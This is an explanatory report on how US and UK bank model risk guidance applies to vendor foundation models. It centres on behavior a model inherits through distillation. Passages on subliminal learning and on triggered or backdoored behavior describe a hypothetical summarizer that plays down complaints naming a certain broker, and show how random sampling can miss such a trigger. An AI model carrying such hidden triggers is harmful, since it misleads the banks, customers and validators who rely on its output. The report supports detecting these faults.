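# Validating inherited behavior in vendor foundation models under bank model risk rules

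## Bank model validation and how foundation models acquire behavior

Model risk management is how a bank approves, validates, monitors and controls the models it relies on. It was developed for statistical models that estimate quantities such as a borrower's chance of default, the value of a bond, or the loss a portfolio might suffer in a bad week. Banks now also use foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and many office tools. Few banks build these models, and most cannot inspect the inner workings of those they buy. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's tendencies along with its skills. Whether a bank's ordinary checks would find such a tendency depends on what those checks cover and how the model acquired the tendency.

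### What banks check, shown on a credit score

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from such a model, chiefly through decisions based on its output. The agencies' earlier guidance dated from 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it as its own *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017). Under that guidance, harm could arise because a model was wrong or because people used a sound model for a purpose it did not fit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, had reported such misuse at some banks, which were applying credit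 scores to products and regions the scores were not developed for.

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners of credit card lending, describes how a modeler builds a credit score. The modeler collects past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the bank refused. The modeler then uses statistical analysis to find the facts that best separate good accounts from bad, and gives points to each answer on the application form. Suppose that renting a home is worth 25 points, one year with an employer 15, and low card balances 80. An applicant with all three scores 120, so she gets the card if the bank's cut-off is 110.

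Validation is expert review of whether a model works, and it has three parts. One is an assessment of conceptual soundness, which covers the design, the assumptions, the data and the tests that the modeler ran during development. For a credit scorecard, the reviewer checks whether past customers resemble the people who will now apply. The FDIC warned lenders to riskier "subprime" borrowers against using scorecards built only on safer borrowers. The reviewer also checks what the modeler assumed about refused applicants, whose repayment nobody observed, and whether the scorecard still ranks people correctly on a hold-out sample, meaning accounts that the modeler set aside and did not use to build it. The reviewer needs documents for all of these checks, and usually data as well.

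Outcomes analysis compares the scores with what happened afterwards. The reviewer groups accounts by score and calculates the share of each group that fell behind. If that share rises steadily as scores fall, the ranking works. The forecasts can still be wrong. If the bank expected 3 late payers per hundred in a group and got 9, the scorecard needs recalibration even if it ranks people correctly. This test is slow because the bank has to wait for the outcomes. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by their likelihood of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. In the meantime, a bank can benchmark its scores by comparing them with another source, such as a credit bureau's scores. A gap between the two is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove an error, since the benchmark is also a prediction.

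Monitoring continues after approval because customers, products and markets change. One common tool, the population stability index, measures how far the distribution of scores has shifted. It is the sum, over all score bands, of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*), where *a* is the share of today's applicants in the band and *e* is the share of the original sample. The index is zero if the shares have not changed. If half of the original sample scored above the cut-off and 60 percent of applicants now do, the index for those two bands is about 0.04. Banks also track overrides, where a loan officer goes against the score. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work.

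Validation is worth little if the reviewer has a stake in the result. Regulators therefore call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. According to the 2011 guidance, users cannot fill this role alone because they seldom question a result that benefits them. For example, a credit card manager with growth targets is unlikely to complain that the scorecard approves too many people.

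How closely a bank examines a model depends on the model's materiality, which in the 2026 text combines its exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. A scorecard that decides every card application deserves a full review, while one that picks addresses for a mailing may need little more than an entry in the model inventory, the bank's register of its models. Under the 2011 guidance, a useful inventory entry would list a model's inputs and its underlying components, "which may include other models". Of the items on the 2011 list, these come closest to a record of lineage, meaning the earlier models and data a model derives from.

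Change control is the set of rules for deciding which changes need review or fresh validation before use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to log every change to a model's code, allow only approved people to make such changes, and validate material changes before they took effect. If the bank cuts the points its scorecard gives for home ownership, an analyst can run the old and new versions on the same accounts and see which better matches the outcomes. The new text does not use the term "change control", but it lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that determine when a bank should validate.

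Vendor secrecy predates foundation models. In 2007, the FDIC observed that sellers of scorecards sometimes withheld key formulas and offered independent validation reports instead. A bank could still change one input at a time and see how the score changed. That works fairly well for a scorecard, which has a few dozen possible answers and produces a single number. A language model can accept and return any text, so testers can cover only a small fraction of its possible behavior.

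### How a foundation model gets its behavior

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani and colleagues. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) quotes their definition, which covers models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

In pretraining, the broad stage of training, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and trains it on a very large amount of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody writes a rule for how the model should describe a person with two part-time jobs; it learns this from the text. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen collection,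 such as questions paired with good answers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so nearly all of the original model stays in place.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to work in 2006 by Bucilua and colleagues, who used a large model to generate synthetic data and trained small classifiers on it. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues instead trained the student to match the teacher's full set of output probabilities. The two methods can pass different information to the student. For example, if a teacher has written "The applicant's income is", it might give "stable" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, "irregular" 0.3 and "unverified" 0.1. Training on the teacher's text gives the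 student one of these words, most often "stable", while training on the probabilities also shows how likely the less favorable words were. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, call the first method hard-label distillation and the second soft-label distillation.

In the soft-label case, training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities. A standard measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*) over all tokens, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. If the student above gives the three words 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.16. It falls to zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Adding the divergences in the two directions gives the population stability index, which banks already use to detect unwanted drift.

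A developer that does not own the teacher model usually has access only to the text it generates. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality of distilling from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The standard approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers or, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes of later work, on its written-out reasoning. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) collected a teacher's responses to prompts and used LoRA to fine-tune a student on 4,000 of the prompt-response pairs. The student never received the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data.

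At that point distillation is training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote. Synthetic data is the broader category, since a developer may want more examples of a task without trying to copy a particular model. One model can also learn from several others. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small reasoning model whose developers drew a few million synthetic documents from at least four other companies' models, including two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Mistral, and chose among them according to the difficulty of the task. The developers credit those documents with teaching the model to follow instructions and respect answer formats, which are habits a customer notices.

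### Routes of inheritance

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many inputs. An inherited disposition is one that a model acquired from another model, whether or not anyone intended it. The most obvious way this happens is by imitating visible patterns in the other model's output. If a teacher model's summaries regularly call irregular earnings "a concern", a student model trained on them learns to write that too. Someone with the training data could find the phrase and count how often it appears.

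A trait can pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it, so someone reading the data would find no sign of the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect subliminal learning and reports that student models picked up a teacher model's fondness for owls from lists of numbers. Researchers disagree about how widely it occurs. Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer even between different model families, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to one fine-tuning method.

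Triggered behavior appears only when the input contains a particular cue. For example, a summarizer might treat complaints fairly unless they name a certain broker. Triggered behavior that someone planted on purpose is called a backdoor. The category is defined by when the behavior appears, so it can overlap with the other routes, and a model may acquire a cue and its response through copied text or borrowed weights. Triggered behavior needs its own heading because ordinary sampling can miss it if the tester never happens to send the cue. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method designed to catch hidden transfer, but it assumes that the trait shows consistently across tasks and leaves backdoors to future work.

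Direct descent is the simplest mechanism by which a model inherits behavior. A developer takes another model's weights and trains them further, and whatever the new training does not alter remains. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that a foundation model's defects pass to every model adapted from it. If many lenders' tools are built on the same few models, one applicant could encounter the same flaw at several banks.

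Descent is also the best-documented route. In its public training summary for the Gemma 4 models, Google (2026) states under "model dependencies" that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model and that the later members of the family build on it. This entry shows where the weights came from but not whose outputs were in the training data, which is what matters for visible imitation and hidden transfer.

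### What a bank can see

How much of this a bank could investigate depends on how it gets the model. There are four common positions.

| Position | What the bank can send and read | What stays out of sight | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the developer's model over a network | Any text in, text out | Weights and training data | The developer, subject to any promise to keep a version fixed |
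| Uses the model through a cloud host | Any text in, text out | Weights and training data | The developer or the host, depending on their contract |
| Buys software with a model inside | Only what the software accepts and displays | Weights, training data, the vendor's instructions to the model, sometimes the model's name | The software vendor or its supplier |
| Runs downloaded weights | Any text in; text, token probabilities and weights out | Training data, unless the developer publishes it | The bank |

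A bank that calls a model over a network has black-box access, meaning it can only send questions and read answers. Most leading models do not expose the raw scores behind their token probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so the bank cannot see how close the model came to giving a different answer. Using a cloud host adds another company to the contract but does not let the bank see any more of the model.

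A bank that buys finished software is in the worst position to validate the model inside it. The vendor may have added its own instructions and filters, so an odd habit in the output could come from those or from the model. A bank has much more access when it can download the model's weights. For example, anyone can run Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* on their own server under an open license, and the file stays the same until the user replaces it. The bank can test the model as often as it likes and examine its internal workings. But having the model's roughly 31 billion parameters doesn't explain what they do, and the developer still holds the training data.

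### A summarizing tool with a borrowed teacher

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a tool that summarizes loan files and customer complaints. Loan officers read the summaries before they open the files, and complaints staff use them to decide which complaints are urgent. The vendor built the tool on a small model with downloadable weights. It had a much larger model summarize several thousand sample files and complaints, then fine-tuned the small model on those summaries. The vendor sells the result as finished software, so the bank sees only the documents that go in and the summaries that come out.

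Suppose the large model put irregular income near the top of its summaries, in slightly unfavorable words, and made angry complaints sound milder than they were. The small model could have learned both habits by visible imitation. It could also have acquired other behavior by hidden transfer, or a response to a cue that the bank has not yet sent. Its weights also carry whatever behavior its original developer left in them, independent of the large model.

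The tool does not fit well into the bank's procedures because it produces prose, while regulators define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. The 2026 US guidance also excludes generative AI, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin confirms. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021) handbook, which had told examiners that controls on AI should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not it counts as a model. A careful bank would still apply the familiar checks.

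These checks will not work as they do on a scorecard. The bank can eventually compare a credit score with whether the customer paid, but if a summary leaves out a mitigating sentence, somebody has to reread the file to notice. Monitoring for drift can miss a tool that has played down complaints since its first day, because that behavior may not change for years. A review of conceptual soundness might do better, provided that the vendor names the teacher, the large model from which the small one learned, and knows something about it. Change control would matter when the vendor switched to a new teacher, if the bank heard about the switch.

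## What US supervisors ask of banks that use vendor models

Of the three federal agencies that supervise American banks, the OCC oversees national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC divide most state-chartered banks between them. The OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote the 2011 guidance together. Its April 2026 replacement excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). In November, the OCC issued a guide that covers these systems. The OCC wrote the guide for its examiners, but a national bank with a summarizing tool like the one above would find the most relevant advice there.

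### The 2011 guidance on vendor models

In the 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 11-7, the agencies accepted that a vendor might keep parts of a model secret but still expected a bank to manage a bought model by the same principles as one it had built. Before buying a model, the bank was to require evidence of how it worked, what it was for and how it had performed in tests. The agencies also wanted vendors to disclose a model's limitations, keep checking its performance and tell customers the results.

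The bank then had to validate its own use of the product. The agencies suggested that a bank that could not see the code rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing one input at a time). They also wanted the bank to find out what data the vendor had used to build the model and judge how well that data represented the bank's own situation. For example, a lender in rural Ohio might learn that its mortgage score was built on data from borrowers in coastal cities. The bank needed a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

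The request about data comes closest to addressing inherited behavior. The agencies framed it as a question of whether the vendor's data fits the bank's customers, and nothing in the passage suggests they were thinking of data written by another model. But a vendor that fully described the data used to train a distilled model would have to mention the teacher model.

### The April 2026 revision

The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among its main changes. The definition now includes the word "complex", which was not in the 2011 version, and the three agencies exclude simple arithmetic, along with rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. For example, the definition would exclude a rule that blocks any card used in two countries within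 an hour, but would include a model that calculates the probability of fraud from the card's history.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In 2017, the FDIC set its own threshold at $1 billion. The new guidance may still apply to a smaller bank if it has many complex models or does business that is unusual for a community bank. Otherwise, the agencies let a bank with $5 billion in assets follow its own internal practices, even if it buys the same vendor fraud model as a $50 billion bank.

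The guidance is largely unenforceable on its own, even against large banks. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. In a footnote, they reserve the right to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, if a bank never validated its fraud model, an examiner could not criticize it merely for departing from the guidance, but could act if the neglect amounted to an unsafe practice.

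That backstop probably does little to address model lineage. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement, which they said would focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. A missing record of a model's teacher falls under documentation unless it causes a loss.

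Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI stay in scope. The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

The section on vendor products is shorter than it was in 2011:

| Matter | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
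| Evidence about the model | Banks should require it from the vendor, with test results and limitations | Sound practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance |
| Development data | Banks should obtain information and judge whether the data represents their situation | Banks should understand it, though the vendor may withhold the data itself |
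| Monitoring | The vendor monitors and reports to customers; the bank also monitors, using its own outcomes | The bank monitors and analyzes outcomes |
| Customized models | The bank documents and justifies its choices | The bank documents, justifies and evaluates its adjustments |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank needs a contingency plan | No corresponding passage |

The agencies used to tell banks what to demand from a vendor, and now they describe what a bank should understand. A validator can still use the phrase "development data" as a basis for questions. A vendor that will not share its data can often say where the records came from, who labeled them and whether a model wrote any of them. Those answers would show whether a teacher model was involved. If the vendor refuses to answer, the bank has to decide for itself whether to go ahead with the purchase.

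A bank that customizes a vendor model can know more about where its own additions came from than about the underlying product. For example, if it retrains a vendor's fraud model on 5,000 synthetic cases, it can record which model generated them, test the product before and after retraining, and keep both results in the validation file.

The agencies generally expect a bank to validate a model before first using it. They allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, and advise the bank in that case to limit its use of the model or monitor it more closely. A vendor could create such a need by retiring an old version at short notice.

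### A fraud model trained on a language model's judgments

The exclusion has an odd result when a language model helps to build a conventional model. In a hypothetical case, a vendor built a fraud model that estimates the probability of fraud from a transaction's amount, time, place and merchant. Investigators had labeled only a few thousand past transactions, so the vendor had a language model read the case notes on 200,000 more and label each as fraudulent or legitimate. The vendor trained the fraud model on those labels and then no longer needed the language model.

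The fraud model appears to be in scope because it is a complex quantitative method that produces an estimate and is neither generative nor agentic. The language model is generative, so it is out of scope. A bank that followed the guidance would therefore validate the fraud model but would have no instruction to examine the language model whose judgments the fraud model learned to copy. This is an inference from the wording, since the agencies do not discuss such a case.

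A good reply is that labels are data, and data is in scope whoever or whatever produced it. The agencies list a critical assessment of data quality and relevance among the possible tests of a model, and they name development data in the vendor section. The 2011 guidance more explicitly called for developers to identify, justify and document any proxy, meaning data that stands in for what they want to measure. A language model's label marking a transaction as fraudulent is a proxy for an investigator's finding.

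On this reading, which seems better, the validator should at least ask who wrote the labels. She could then have investigators relabel 500 of the transactions and count the disagreements. That would give her a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but she might learn little about errors for a type of merchant that appears only twice in the sample.

The source of the labels also affects the vendor's own test results. Suppose the language model labeled too many transactions at money-transfer shops as fraud. In a hold-out sample with 1,000 transactions at such shops, it labeled 100 as fraud, but only 20 of those were. The fraud model learns the pattern and flags the same 100. A test report based on the language model's labels would show no errors at these shops, even though 80 of the 100 flags are false alarms. The bank would discover this only by comparing the flags with confirmed fraud.

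A bank can compare a card fraud model's predictions with outcomes fairly soon, because customers dispute charges they did not make. This comparison is harder for other uses. Banks that report suspected money laundering to the authorities rarely learn whether the suspicion was right. In credit scoring, a vendor might use a language model to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the model underestimated repayment by people with irregular incomes, the finished scorecard would refuse more of them, and without loans they could not show that the estimates were wrong.

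A conventional model can inherit only a limited range of behavior this way. A fraud model that produces one number can learn a bias in its labels, including one that applies only to certain merchants, but it cannot flatter a customer or slant a summary. Still, the same bias can reach a bank through several products. The agencies advise banks to look at model risk in aggregate, including the risk from shared data and methods. If three vendors had used one language model to label fraud cases, complaints and loan applications, its bias could appear in all three products. A bank whose inventory listed only the finished models would have no way to see the connection.

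A model built from a language model's weights is harder to classify. A developer can take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single probability, and fine-tune the result to detect fraud in written notes. The finished model never generates text, but most of its weights come from a model that did. The guidance doesn't define generative AI, so a bank could defend classifying the finished model as generative or as non-generative. Classifying it by its output, as non-generative, fits better with a definition of "model" based on quantitative estimates. It would also bring this direct inheritance of weights under ordinary validation, with "development data" covering whatever the developer knows about the original model.

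### The OCC's framework for examiners

*Super Intelligence* (OCC Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework for examiners on November 4, 2026. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (SI), a term that includes ordinary chatbots. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with SI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. It says the principles in its April bulletin apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, while the new framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic systems.

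The framework creates no obligations. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, and it tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. Still, a bank that knows what its examiner may look at has an obvious reason to prepare. The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars, with two of the components appearing twice:

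| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Preventing unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human involvement; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Governance; human involvement; performance monitoring; reporting |
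| Resilience | Containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls still work | Testing; documentation; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Examiners look more closely at uses that could cause more harm. In an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, the OCC suggests that banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much the bank lets the system decide or do. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

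The summarizing tool is hard to place on this scale. Loan officers make the decisions, so human oversight looks strong. But if they gradually stop opening the files, what the tool's summaries include will start to affect who gets a loan, without anyone having approved that change. A bank that classified the tool only once, at purchase, could leave it in too low a tier.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the components one by one. Provenance, meaning where a system came from, appears in two of them. A bank may link it to the system's inventory entry and may consider it when classifying the risk of a use. For a distilled model, a useful provenance entry would name the teacher model as well as the supplier, which is more than the 2011 inventory list required. The bank can name the teacher only if the vendor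 knows which model it was and shares that information.

A bank may document what a system is for and assess the risk of each use before deployment and after a material change. This is a firmer prompt to revisit a system than the April guidance gives. It works well when the bank makes the change, but a vendor that switches to a new teacher model may consider the switch routine.

Morrison Foerster reports that some familiar principles of model risk management "may be instructive". A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the use in question. The grounds for adapting them include a system's rate of change, its tendency to give different answers to the same question, and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. Frequent updates could lead a bank to test a model more often, because last month's results may no longer apply. They could also lead it to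 decide that full validation isn't worth the effort and to spend the money on monitoring instead.

The data governance component partly answers the question about the fraud model. It covers the lineage of data, including new data that a system creates through means such as "synthetic generation". If a bank's own staff used a language model to label transactions, an examiner could trace the labels from the language model into the fraud model. The examiner has less basis for doing so if the vendor labeled the transactions before the sale, because the framework concerns the bank's use of SI, and the bank used only the finished product.

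Performance monitoring may address rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. That matters for triggered behavior, which hardly affects an average. Suppose a tool that summarizes complaints plays them down only when they name a certain broker, who appears in one complaint in 5,000. A bank that rereads 200 randomly chosen complaints a month will check 2,400 in a year, and its chance of drawing at least one that names the broker is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^2,400, or about 38 percent. The reviewer would then have to notice that the summary was too mild and connect this to the broker's name.

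How widely, rigorously and independently a bank tests a tool may depend on how material its use is, so the tool's risk tier could determine whether anyone looks for such a cue. The OCC places third-party and vendor risk in the assurance pillar, along with testing and audit, which provide evidence that controls work. A bank with black-box access would have to get much of that evidence from the vendor.

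Only OCC examiners use this framework. State banking supervisors produced a playbook for their own examiners in September 2026. A state-chartered bank could therefore face different questions than a national bank that runs the same tool.

### The 2023 guidance on third parties

In June 2023 the three federal agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, which they define as business arrangements with another entity "by contract or otherwise". The guidance applies to the summarizing tool because a vendor supplies it, whether or not the tool counts as a model. The April exclusion did not change this guidance, so for many foundation models it is the most specific guidance the agencies still give banks.

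The guidance replaced the OCC's earlier expectations and follows a relationship through five stages, as 360factors' *OCC Third-Party Risk Management* explains. For the summarizing tool, they might go like this:

1. In planning, the bank decides how much harm a slanted summary could do and whether it needs the tool.
2. In due diligence, it asks the vendor which model is inside and whose output the vendor trained it on.
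3. In contract negotiation, it asks for notice before the vendor changes either.
4. In ongoing monitoring, it checks a sample of summaries against the files.
5. In termination, it needs a way to carry on without the tool, and perhaps copies of old summaries to explain past decisions.

The agencies anticipated that vendors might not cooperate. If a bank cannot get the information it wants, the guidance recommends that it document what is missing, understand the risk and look for ways to reduce it. A bank with little bargaining power can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, look for another supplier or negotiate together with other banks. This advice is sensible, but a bank may well record that the vendor would not identify the teacher model and buy the tool anyway.

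In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), on third-party risk management (TPRM), bank trade groups asked the agencies to keep the 2023 guidance, train examiners better in applying it, and adjust expectations to banks' actual bargaining position. They also want clearer limits on a bank's duty to supervise "Nth parties", the suppliers of its suppliers and so on down the chain.

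Foundation models make that chain hard to follow, because behavior can pass between models whose developers have no supply contract with each other. The vendor of the summarizing tool has a contract with the bank, but it may have only a standard open license from the developer of the small model, and it may have used the large teacher model for a week under ordinary terms of service. The teacher's developer supplies nothing to the finished product and would not normally appear on a list of subcontractors, yet the teacher may have shaped the tool's dispositions more than any company on the list did. To find out, a bank would have to ask separately about training data.

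The trade groups also describe a shift from validating models in advance toward managing risk in real time. Real-time checks are good at catching sudden failures, such as a tool that starts leaving out account numbers after an update. Like drift monitoring, they can miss a disposition the model has had from the start.

US regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for their vendors, as Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes. Covington also sees signs that the OCC may be interested in regulating some vendors more directly.

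### A gap, or room for practice to develop

The agencies presented the April exclusion as an issue they would return to. The OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) described the request as still forthcoming and argued that neither the old guidance nor the new dealt adequately with such systems. The same month, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin interpreted the OCC's regular report on banking risks as a sign that guidance was coming.

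American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the exclusion left a gap. The commentary accepts that the 2011 framework fitted language models badly and was slowing their careful use. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, while examiners will keep asking banks how they monitor, test and challenge their generative AI. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though the agencies had called it guidance. On this view, a bank gains less freedom than it might think, because the expectations remain and it now has to guess what they are.

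Others think general duties are enough for now. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators consider the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance, and holds that banks must face its risks regardless. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, went further in September, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use to make sure these systems operate safely. This position also has a practical basis, because a detailed rule written in 2024 might have told banks to test a fixed model once a year, which would make little sense for a product that its vendor updates every month.

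The two sides mostly agree that banks still have to manage the risk, but they disagree about whether a bank can work out how from general principles. It probably can for familiar dangers, such as a chatbot that invents a fee or leaks an account number, because the failure is easy to recognize and staff know whom to call. General principles work less well for inherited dispositions, because a risk manager who has never heard of distillation has no particular reason to ask a vendor which model generated its training data.

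Specific guidance also helps banks negotiate with vendors. Under the 2011 text, a bank buying a credit model could tell the vendor that regulators expected the bank to obtain developmental evidence. A bank buying a summarizing tool in 2026 can cite the 2023 guidance on due diligence, which does not mention teacher models, or the discussion of provenance in a framework that the OCC says is not meant for banks. A large bank may get an answer anyway because the vendor wants its business, but a community bank with forty branches and a standard contract has much less bargaining power.

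## What UK, Canadian and Singaporean supervisors ask

Unlike the US agencies, bank supervisors in the UK, Canada and Singapore have not excluded generative AI. Neither the British nor the Canadian text appears to mention distillation or model-written training data, and neither do news reports and law firms' summaries of the Singaporean guidelines. A bank that wants to know where its summarizing tool's behavior came from must therefore base the question on broader expectations about vendors, data and change.

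### The United Kingdom

The main British text is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on May 17, 2024. The PRA wants banks to treat model risk management as a "risk discipline in its own right".

SS1/23 applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. Firms without this approval use standard formulas. *PS6/23* (PRA, 2023) explains that the PRA settled on this scope after a consultation. The principles apply to all of an in-scope firm's models, not only those it uses to calculate capital.

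The scope of SS1/23 is odd for language models because it doesn't depend on how much a firm uses them. A bank with an approved mortgage model is covered even if it runs the summarizing tool on only 500 complaints a year, but a building society that uses the standard formulas and runs the tool on 50,000 is not. The London branch of an American bank is also not covered, because it is not incorporated in the UK.

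The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. Both definitions start from a quantitative method that applies statistical or other theories to turn input into output, but the PRA also allows the input and output to be qualitative. A language model converts words into numbers, applies a statistical method to them and converts the result back into words, so the summarizing tool fits the definition fairly well. The PRA published the definition only six months after ChatGPT's release, so it probably had other models in mind.

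SS1/23 has five principles:

1. A bank identifies its models, keeps an inventory and sorts them into tiers by risk.
2. The board sets the framework, and a named senior manager answers for it.
3. Developers document and test a model's design, data and performance.
4. People independent of the developers validate the model and keep checking it.
5. The bank limits the damage when a model falls short, for example by adjusting its output or restricting its use.

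The last principle helps when a bank suspects an inherited behavior but cannot prove it. Suppose a reviewer thinks the tool describes irregular income too harshly but has only a dozen examples. The bank could require loan officers to open the full file whenever an applicant has more than one employer. It would not need to know which model the behavior came from, or even whether it was inherited.

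#### Models from outside the bank

The PRA covers vendor models under governance because it holds a bank's board and senior managers responsible for model risk, whoever built the model. It expects the bank to satisfy itself that the vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as the bank's own models. The bank should also verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the model, and monitor the results using its own outcomes.

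The first of these expectations is harder to meet for a distilled model than it looks, because the vendor may test the model against its teacher, much as the fraud vendor used a language model's labels. Suppose the small model's summaries agreed with the teacher's on 480 of 500 test files, or 96 percent. If both models made the same 30 angry complaints sound mild, those cases would count among the 480 agreements.

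A validator who knew that the benchmark was the teacher model would ask for a second comparison, with summaries written by experienced staff. Validators therefore have reason to ask which model was the teacher, because the answer affects how they judge the quality of the vendor's validation. A vendor is also more likely to answer a question about how it measured accuracy than a broad demand for its training data.

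The PRA's expectations on development data give the bank another reason to ask. The PRA expects developers to show that the data suits the model's purpose and represents the customers concerned, and to document any proxy. A teacher model's summary is arguably a proxy for a competent person's summary, just as a language model's fraud label is a proxy for an investigator's finding. On that reading, the bank's file on the tool should record that a model wrote the examples, and the validator should assess what difference that makes. The PRA does not spell out this application, and a vendor could reply that the summaries are just its training data, but they still substitute for human judgment.

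#### Complexity and explainability

Under SS1/23, a bank tiers its models by materiality and complexity. For newer techniques, the PRA lets the bank consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent the model is, and whether its designers or data could have introduced bias. A tool whose vendor will not discuss how it was trained would therefore tend to be placed in a higher tier than an equally material tool with good documentation.

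This is a sensible incentive because it discourages secrecy. A higher tier normally brings more frequent review and more senior approval, but no more information about the model. A bank with black-box access could end up repeating the same tests every six months instead of every two years. Repetition helps if the model changes between tests, but it does little to reveal a disposition the tests were not designed to detect, unless the bank uses the extra reviews to try different questions.

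#### When the vendor replaces the small model

SS1/23 also covers model changes, including small changes that together amount to a material one. Cumulative changes matter when a vendor updates its product often.

Suppose the summarizing tool omits a mitigating fact in 2 percent of summaries when the bank approves it, and each monthly update adds half a percentage point. The bank treats a rise of more than one point as material, which triggers a review. If it compares each version only with the previous one, no update will trigger a review, and after a year the tool will omit mitigating facts in 8 percent of summaries. If it compares each version with the one it approved, the third update will trigger a review.

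The bank might still miss the rise in omissions after the third update. In a sample of 200 summaries, it would expect 4 omissions at the original rate and 7 after three updates, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the end of the year it would expect 16. Comparing each version with the approved one therefore works best when the bank runs them all on a large, fixed set of files.

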